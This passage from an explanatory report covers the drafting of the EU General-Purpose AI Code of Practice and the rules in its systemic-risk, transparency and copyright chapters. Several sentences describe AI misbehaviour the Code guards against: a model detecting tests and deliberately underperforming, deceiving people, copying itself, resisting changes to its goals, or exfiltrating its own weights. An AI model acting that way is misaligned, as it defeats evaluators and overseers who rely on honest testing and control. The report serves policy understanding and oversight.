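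In reply, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had an equal chance to take part, using "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

The second half of that reply is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe the provider workshops as an extra channel. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions workshops for civil society only as something the chairs were planning, at a time when providers were about to have their fourth round. Unequal access is therefore well established, but the claim about the missing minutes is less certain because it depends on unnamed sources.

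In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers in the plenary, but individual participants could say less there than in any other part of the process.

The chairs do not seem to have answered the investigation as a group. They had written in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Peukert also disclosed his outside meetings in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*.

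To discuss the second draft, Peukert met at least six AI developers: OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Midjourney. In the same weeks he met two rights holders, the picture agency Getty Images and the German press agency dpa. The numbers were about even on the third draft, when he met with OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, and with dpa and two publishers' associations. Developers thus had more meetings with him while he was preparing the third draft, which rights holders later rejected. But he also met privately with rights holders, academics and a digital rights foundation. The list covers only copyright, not the three groups that worked on systemic risk.

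On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, so he may well have had good sources, but the paper does not name the companies or date the meetings.

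Peukert's list includes no meeting with a company about the final version. He discussed that version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments between 25 and 27 June. Nemitz and Oueslati were writing about the Commission's conduct, not his, so the list does not refute them.

The campaigners also complained about the consultants the AI Office had hired: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The paying members of CEPS include the largest American technology companies.

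Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious, saying that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem even when they are legal. The consultants' reported tasks were mostly organisational. Only summarising comments could have affected the text, because a summary can omit or soften a point, but nobody has shown that this happened.

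### Protests and a withdrawal

The third draft set off most of the protests. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the process on 2 April 2025, saying that the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and that the technology industry had too much influence (Agence Europe, *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*). Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft did not contain a single concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

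Other critics stayed in the drafting process. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part helped the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might let the minimum standards drop further. The organisations that stayed mostly protested by letter. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups objected that the third draft made it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights and risks of child sexual abuse material. Organisations of authors, publishers and musicians rejected the draft's copyright rules and told Fortune (2025) that having no code would be better.

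Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, on 25 March. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led it for the Council under Spain's presidency. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a Code of Practice to narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on.

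This was an objection to the procedure as much as to the draft. Article 56 lets experts and companies fill in details, but not decide that a risk the legislators meant to cover is optional. But both sides could claim to be applying the Act, because it defines systemic risk loosely.

The last protest came after the closing plenary on 3 July. Participants learned there that the Code would no longer require providers of models with systemic risk to publish their Safety and Security Frameworks or Model Reports. A Framework is a provider's written policy for assessing and reducing risks, and a Model Report describes how the provider applied that policy to a model. The presenters said the Act gave no legal basis for requiring publication.

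In *Code of Practice*, an open letter of 4 July 2025, the European Writers' Council and several AI safety organisations disputed this reading and asked for the earlier wording back. The final Code came out six days later, which left them very little time to argue their case.

### The American letter and the missed deadline

The United States also objected to the third draft. On 25 April 2025, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in that form.

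The letter is not public, and accounts of it come from people who had seen it or knew of its contents. According to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg story, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause implementing the whole Act until it had dealt with the American concerns. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* describes the letter as a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, and says the mission asked the EU to at least fix the flaws if it would not pause the Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the mission also suggested streamlining the draft and deleting certain provisions.

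The Commission confirmed receiving the letter but did not pause the Act, and providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned. It is harder to know whether the letter changed the Code, because the American government and American companies wanted similar things, and the same edit could have been a response to either.

A week after the letter became known, the Commission missed the 2 May deadline. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) cites an AI Office official who said that participants had asked for longer consultations, and that American companies were still "very proactive" and had not pulled back since the change of administration in Washington. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* put more weight on the many criticisms of the draft and on intense lobbying by the large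 technology companies.

The drafting had been running late for months. The AI Office had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but the chairs published it on 11 March. In their opening statement, they wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. Less than eight weeks remained before 2 May, so it would have been difficult to hold a fourth round of comments and complete the text by then even without pressure from Washington. That pressure may help explain why the Code took until July.

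As a result, providers had 23 days between the publication of the Code and the start of their duties, instead of the three months in the original timetable. The delay also weakened the Commission's threat to write common rules of its own. In May or June it could hardly have prepared them by August, so companies knew it needed the Code to succeed.

### Company influence and the need for signatures

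Critics of the Code attribute the final text to company influence. They say providers had better access, asked for weaker rules and got them. A more sympathetic explanation is that a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it, so the chairs had to write rules that companies would accept.

The best evidence that companies influenced the Code concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The shared wording shows that the companies coordinated, but the chairs may have had their own reasons for making the change.

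Changes that match companies' objections may not be concessions to those companies. Google and Microsoft also attacked a duty to check whether third-party datasets respected copyright, which the chairs softened in the third draft and removed from the final text. But COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the chair told the plenary that all categories of stakeholders had criticised the duty. These stakeholders may still have disagreed about what the rule should be.

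The text also did not move steadily in the companies' direction. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had protested against the third draft, called the final version "more balanced" than the earlier ones and welcomed its broader treatment of risks to democracy and human rights. WITNESS had no reason to flatter the organisers, whose closed-door process with industry it criticised in the same article. If a few companies had controlled the last months of drafting, they would have been unlikely to allow these changes, although critics also suffered defeats in those months, including the loss of the publication requirement in July.

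When the Code was published, EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered it down, Dawn reported. Academic work has so far added little independent evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how the Act applies to AI systems that act on their own, concludes that industry participation shaped the Code to a significant extent, but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati among its sources. More usefully, it observes that the rules on general-purpose models came late in the legislative process and remained underspecified. The chairs therefore had much to decide, and participants with large policy teams had many chances to influence them.

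There is more direct evidence that the wish for signatures mattered. In February 2025, Meta's global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the Code as it stood, and Google cast doubt on its participation. About a week later, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft, which was weaker in several places, followed in March. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet in May stressed that it was important for companies to sign. Even a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

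Nemitz and Oueslati accept that this happened but argue that it was a mistake. They write that the EU treated signatures as the measure of success, which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They point out that the Commission could have given the Code general validity, making it the official yardstick even for companies that had not signed. Relying on signatures was therefore partly a political choice. Imposing the Code would have meant a dispute with the largest developers, and probably with the US government, when the AI Office had few staff and could not fine anyone for another year.

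The two explanations therefore overlap, because the need for signatures itself gave companies influence. A company whose signature the Commission wants can state its terms in public, as Meta did, without relying on a private workshop. Equal access for civil society would have made the process fairer, but it would not have reduced that bargaining power.

### Who can correct the Code

The decision to have independent experts write the Code caused a further problem after publication. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but a member of the European Parliament noticed that the Code seems to exempt them in certain circumstances. The member asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission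 replied that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

On that view, a mistake in a single clause can stand for a long time, because the Commission says it cannot amend the text, and rejecting the whole Code would do far more harm than leaving the mistake in place. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity.

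## The Code's rules on systemic risk

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest of the three, applies only to models with systemic risk. One company, xAI, signed only this chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands the four short duties in Article 55 of the Act into ten commitments. The leaders of three working groups wrote the chapter that contains them. The commitments form a procedure in which a company writes down how it manages risk, identifies and analyses a model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards, reports to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release. The steps are detailed, but each company sets its own limit on how much risk is acceptable.

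### The framework

A signatory starts with its Safety and Security Framework, the policy it will apply to its models. The Framework must describe:

- the points during development at which the company will run extra tests;
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable;
- which safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- when it expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has now;
- who inside the company is responsible for what;
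- how it will update the Framework.

Most of this depends on risk tiers, which are levels of danger that a company defines mainly by what a model can do. For biological weapons, a company might define one tier as a model that helps a trained biologist work faster, and a higher tier as a model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company therefore has to decide, before it builds a more dangerous model, what safeguards that model would need.

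The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approval. Every update needs a changelog that explains what the company changed and why.

At least once a year, the company must also assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed its own rules, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. The chapter does not require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the Office would have to ask for it.

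### Four fixed risks and an open list

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
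- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company must then identify other risks and list them under five headings taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples to draw on, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power, environmental harm and child sexual abuse material. The company must also take into account what it knows about similar models and any information it receives from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

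A risk on this list counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model.

A company could use the first of these conditions to exclude discrimination, arguing that it is not specific to the abilities of its newest model because small and old models can also produce biased text. The AI Office could reply that a more capable model, which businesses trust with more decisions, discriminates in ways that an old one could not. The chapter does not settle that argument, and the company makes the first judgement.

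Even when a company accepts an additional risk as systemic, the rules for that risk are looser than for the four fixed risks. The company must set measurable tiers for the fixed risks, but it may use other criteria for an additional risk if tiers are unsuitable.

### Testing a model and deciding to release it

For each risk, the company works out scenarios in which harm could occur, then gathers evidence on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some evidence comes from sources outside the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews, but most comes from model evaluations, which test what the model can do and tends to do.

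A test can easily underestimate a model's abilities. The testers may write poor instructions or give the model too little computing time, and a model that detects a test may deliberately do badly. The chapter therefore requires elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out the model's full abilities. Testers must try at least as hard as the people who might realistically misuse the model, and give it the same kinds of tools it will have in real products. The chapter also suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

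The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or with a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring risk tiers and thresholds without enough guidance on how to use them to manage risk effectively. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing AI benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists for companies to examine, and found that the benchmarks miss some of them.

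The company then compares its evidence with its own criteria and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that a test missed something or that users will get around a safeguard. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code goes further than the Act, which does not explicitly require providers to withhold a dangerous model. Signatories have promised to withhold a model, but only if it fails a test that they wrote themselves.

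### Safeguards and the Model Report

The chapter lets the company choose its safeguards against misuse. It suggests filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The chosen safeguards must withstand people who are trying to defeat them.

The rules on model theft are more specific. A company must protect its models at least against insiders and against criminal groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include the AI models themselves, which might try to copy their own parameters out of the company. The minimum doesn't cover government hackers, but a company must also protect against any other attackers it expects, and a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect government hackers.

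A model is exempt from the Code's security rules if a more capable model is free to download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it covers more models each time someone releases a stronger open-weight one.

In the Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office how it applied its Framework to one model. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also give all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can see more than the scores. The company may redact the report only where national security laws require it.

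The Model Report is due by the day of release, and the AI Office does not have to approve it. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent a shorter interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. A company could therefore release a model before the AI Office had seen the full test results.

### Who is responsible inside the company

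The company must also assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The chapter describes a set-up that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk, such as a chief risk officer, does not also run research or products. This separation matters because people responsible for releasing a model have an incentive to judge it safe.

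It is not obvious what the Code's rules on allocating responsibility for risk require of a company with an unusual structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for interpreting them. It came out on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the duties began and almost three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

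### Reporting serious incidents

The chapter turns the Act's "without undue delay" into a deadline for each type of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
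| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Deadlines run from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, not from when the harm happens. A company that looks less carefully may therefore have a later deadline. To counter this, the chapter requires companies to review outside sources such as police and media reports, and to tell users and downstream providers how to report incidents.

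The company must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses. A near miss alone does not require a report, but it may require the company to revise its Model Report.

The Code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, according to *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form helps companies with what to write, but they also need to know how serious a breach must be to require a report and how much the model must have contributed to it.

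### One model from training to an attack

Suppose a signatory is planning its first model with systemic risk. On 1 March 2027 it learns that the training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so under the Act it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It notifies the Commission on the last day, 15 March, which gives it until 12 April to approve its Framework.

During training, the company runs quick automated tests at the points it named in the Framework. In early June it publishes a call for outside evaluators. They and the company's own team test the model for most of July and August, and find that it is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company expected. The results put the model in a higher tier for cyber offence, which requires stronger monitoring of users under the Framework. The company adds the monitoring, repeats the assessment, concludes that the risk is now acceptable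 and releases the model on 1 September.

On 8 November the company learns that criminals used the model to break into a hospital group and permanently destroyed the systems that run its wards. The company would have five days to file its first report on a serious breach, but it has only two because the attack also irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It blocks the accounts, closes the gap in its monitoring and considers the incident resolved on 20 December.

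| Date | What is due | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notification of the model | Commission |
| 12 April | Approval of the Framework | Inside the company |
| 19 April | Full text of the Framework | AI Office |
| 1 September | Model Report, on the day of release | AI Office |
| 10 November | Initial incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| 8 December | Intermediate report | The same |
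| 18 February 2028 | Final incident report, at the latest | The same |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report, at the latest | AI Office |
| 1 September 2028 | Yearly assessment of the Framework, at the latest | Inside the company |

The attack also undermines the company's argument that its monitoring made the model safe enough. The company must therefore revise its Model Report within a reasonable time, probably well before March, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

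In this example, the AI Office receives five or more documents in a year, but the company never has to wait for an answer. If officials thought in September that the company had set its cyber tiers too high, they would have to object after the release, using the Commission's powers under the Act.

### Rights and democracy in the drafts

The drafters changed the list of compulsory risks more visibly than anything else in the chapter. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six from the first draft: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Meyer (2025) traces what then happened to the risks to rights and democracy in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

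| Text | Large-scale discrimination | Risks to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory, including large-scale disinformation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory as manipulation, such as election interference |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Companies must consider it but may find it not systemic | Manipulation compulsory; companies must consider other risks |

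The third draft prompted the protest by lawmakers who had negotiated the Act. Their letter of 25 March 2025 made a legal argument as well as a political one. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as to health and security. The signatories accused the drafters of confusing which models belong in the upper tier with which harms their providers must examine. They argued that a model may enter the tier because of its capabilities, but its provider must then examine every kind of harm in the definition.

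The same definition weakens this argument by limiting systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, words the drafters could cite in support of a narrow list. But a list that makes it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights is hard to reconcile with a definition that names those rights. A company might reasonably conclude that its model poses no such risk, but only after assessing whether it does.

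A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and would not take a position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the group on companies' internal governance, noted the letter's suggestions and said the drafters looked forward to working with everyone on the final version. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and came away optimistic. He suspected pressure from Washington and thought it "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

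The final text gave the lawmakers part of what they wanted. Companies must consider risks to rights and democracy whenever they assess a model. They must also consider child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) had criticized the third draft for moving both to a voluntary appendix. That draft narrowed the duty in March, and the final text restored it in July only as a duty to consider these risks, without the first two drafts' guarantee that discrimination would count.

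According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection, but worried about how it would work in practice. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) also calls it a compromise, and points out that the list of four fixed risks barely mentions fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation.

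Automated AI research, the other risk dropped from the first draft's list, was mostly moved to other parts of the Code. The final text mentions models that create or improve other models in its description of loss of control, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that companies should look for.

### What happened to the other safeguards

The final text keeps the third draft's requirement for independent **outside evaluation** of most models before release, and specifies who qualifies to do it. After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

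A company that searches early but finds no qualified evaluator may still release the model if it allows for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so this exception could matter a good deal. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence that evaluators need, and the AI Office has held a workshop on the subject.

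A change announced at the closing plenary reduced what companies must publish. They now have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive information. The AI Office still sees the full documents, but outside researchers, journalists and rival companies have less chance to spot a weak argument that the small office missed. California law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks.

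**Protection of whistleblowers** is weaker in the final text than in the third draft. The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. The final text lists non-retaliation as one of seven examples of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like, together with anonymous staff surveys and good communication from leadership.

The EU's whistleblower directive still protects people who report breaches of the Act, whatever the Code says, and the Commission has opened a confidential reporting channel (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But many of the people who would know about a dangerous model work in the United States, where the directive may give them little protection. A clear promise from their employer would have protected them better.

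A company has fewer duties for a model that is **"similarly safe or safer"** than an earlier reference model. It doesn't need outside evaluators, doesn't have to publish summaries, and can skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. This sensibly avoids testing a smaller version of a flagship model as if it were new.

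The choice of reference model is more doubtful. A company can use a model that went through the full assessment, or any model released before the Code came out in July 2025, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. A model from before the Code may never have passed such an assessment. This loophole gets smaller with time, since it covers only new models that are no more capable than one from mid-2025.

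Companies decided **the level of acceptable risk** throughout. The chairs dropped performance indicators, which might have made the companies' choices easier to compare. Article 56 of the Act foresees such indicators for the Code where appropriate, but the European Commission's text of the third draft contained none and stated that none should be expected in the final version. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

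There is a practical defence for letting companies set their own level of acceptable risk. Nobody could have set a number for acceptable biological risk in 2025 that would still have made sense a year later, and a low limit that no one could measure would have encouraged companies to comply only on paper. The drawback is that two companies with equally dangerous models can reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

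### Does writing down existing practice add force?

Several large developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. In April 2025, Lily Stelling and other researchers compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety measures. This overlap made it hard for companies to call the draft unworkable, but it also gave critics reason to ask what the draft would change.

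However, a company can include a relevant passage without making a firm promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The scores measure what companies put in writing, not what they do, and some of the criteria are a matter of judgement. They also hold a young industry to the standards of old ones. The pattern of gaps is more informative than the totals:

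- Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before.
- None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.
- Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

The Code has provisions on each of these points. It requires open-ended testing and a written justification for acceptance criteria, and its example of how to assign responsibility includes a separate risk executive and an internal audit function. For most companies, the chapter goes well beyond their previous written commitments.

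The Code also makes it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had done so without a clear justification. Under the Code, a company can still weaken its Framework, but it has to explain the change to the AI Office within days.

The chapter's most demanding requirement may be that a Framework be state-of-the-art, which the glossary defines as going beyond "best practice", the methods that providers generally accept. If one company finds a better way to test for deception, the others should not be able to defend an older method just because most of the industry uses it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Their criteria are not the Code's, but the gap suggests how much a strict reading could require.

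The AI Office would have to insist on that reading, and much of the wording is vague enough for companies to resist it. For example, measures must be "appropriate" and protection "adequate". Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly judge safety by their own criteria, and that nobody requires them to disclose the decisions they make about matters such as when to stop testing or what counts as a conclusive result. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can compare them. This criticism is somewhat too strong for signatories, who must keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request and must justify each release in the Model Report, although the public sees little of this information.

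Companies can present the Code as a description of what they already do. Days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI gave an account of how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account may be accurate without showing whether the practices are good enough.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw the chapter as a minimum standard that might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. *From Code to Compliance*, a report by the think tank interface, argued that the chapter's success would depend on the political will and capacity to enforce it. The two views are compatible, because a standard can spread by example even if its regulator enforces it weakly, but companies would then follow only the parts they find convenient.

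In the EU, the legal consequences of a company breaking its own Framework are also indirect. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. The maximum fine in the EU is far higher, but the Commission would have to show that the company breached the Act itself. If the company had ignored its Framework, that would be strong evidence of a breach. A company that fully followed a weak Framework would be harder to penalise, because the AI Office would have to argue that the company's own definition of acceptable risk was wrong.

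## The Code's rules on transparency and copyright

The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model, however capable the model is. Both are short. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in the whole Code, of which five concern copyright and three transparency. A separate, mandatory Commission template sets out what providers must publish about their training data. For most of the first year, the largest developers published nothing on it.

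### The documentation form

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford University researcher, led work on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). The main part of the chapter is a form for everything a provider must document about a model under Article 53. The first entries are the provider's legal name, the model's exact name and evidence that a given copy of the model is authentic. Later entries cover the details that the Act lists, from architecture to energy consumption.

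The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses to mark who should receive each entry. Providers give downstream providers the entries marked for them without being asked. The AI Office has to request its entries, stating the legal basis and purpose each time, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. An official with a vague suspicion about a model would therefore need to form a specific question before requesting information.

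The chapter encourages providers to consider publishing parts of the form, but an author or newspaper that wants to know what data a company used to train its model can rely only on the separate public summary.

### The opt-out in copyright law

Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining. It covers anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies that copy it for profit. If the rightsholder opts out under Article 4(3), a company needs a licence. For web content, the opt-out must be machine-readable (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

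The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. Owners have used it since the 1990s to guide search engines, but it is poorly suited to copyright. It applies to a website rather than to individual works, so a photographer cannot use it to protect a picture that somebody else has posted. An owner who wants to keep AI crawlers out but stay visible in search engines also has to know the AI crawlers' names.

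### What signatories promise on copyright

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard led the work on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025). Signatories promise to:

- keep a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it;
- crawl only content they can lawfully access, without getting around paywalls, and leave out piracy sites;
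- obey robots.txt and certain other machine-readable opt-outs;
- use technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright in the training material, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- name a contact for rightsholders and handle their complaints.

Signatories need not publish their copyright policy or even a summary of it, and the law firm Paul, Weiss called this "a fairly loose requirement". However, they must publish information about their crawlers and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, according to Bristows, another law firm. According to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, piracy sites are those that infringe copyright on a commercial scale, and the Commission is to publish a list of them.

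The promise about opt-outs applies only when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone else do it. If the signatory trains on pages that a third party has already collected, the chapter leaves the matter to ordinary copyright law. This is a large gap, because many developers use Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages.

A more basic weakness of the complaints procedure is that rightsholders must give reasons for a complaint, which is difficult if they don't know whether the company used their work.

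### How the copyright rules changed

The drafters made other cuts besides removing the duty to check third-party datasets. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) described the third draft as significantly more streamlined than the second, with fewer copyright measures.

The third draft also required only "best efforts" to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt. Slaughter and May, a law firm, pointed out that the directive contains no such allowance. A company could therefore comply with the Code but still infringe copyright if it missed a valid opt-out despite its best efforts.

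The final text no longer mentions best efforts. Signatories must comply with other protocols only if a standards body has adopted them or they are state-of-the-art and technically workable. In December 2025, four months after the duties began, the Commission opened a consultation on which protocols qualify, according to SCL (2025).

Another change weakened the wording on opt-outs. The third draft (European Commission, 2025) aimed to "ensure" that signatories respect them, while the final version aims to "help ensure" this. But the rule on infringing output became stricter. The third draft asked for reasonable efforts against models that repeatedly produce infringing output, whereas the final text requires safeguards to prevent it.

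### The template for training data

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers had to start using it. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a summary must cover every stage of training, from the first large run to later fine-tuning. The provider must publish it by the day of release, both on its website and wherever it distributes the model. The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

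| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has licences, and for what kinds of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its own web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, period, types of site, and a list of domains |
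| Users of its products | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market, some information about others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images. The provider gives the total amount of data only as a broad range. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

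The list of domains, the most revealing part, must contain the top 10% of all domains by the amount of content the provider took from them. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of this list confused developers from the start.

Suppose a large company trained a model on Common Crawl, a private collection of books from a data broker, and usable text that its own crawler collected from 2 million domains. The company must list the 200,000 crawled domains that supplied the most text.

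| Rightsholder | What the summary reveals | What it leaves out |
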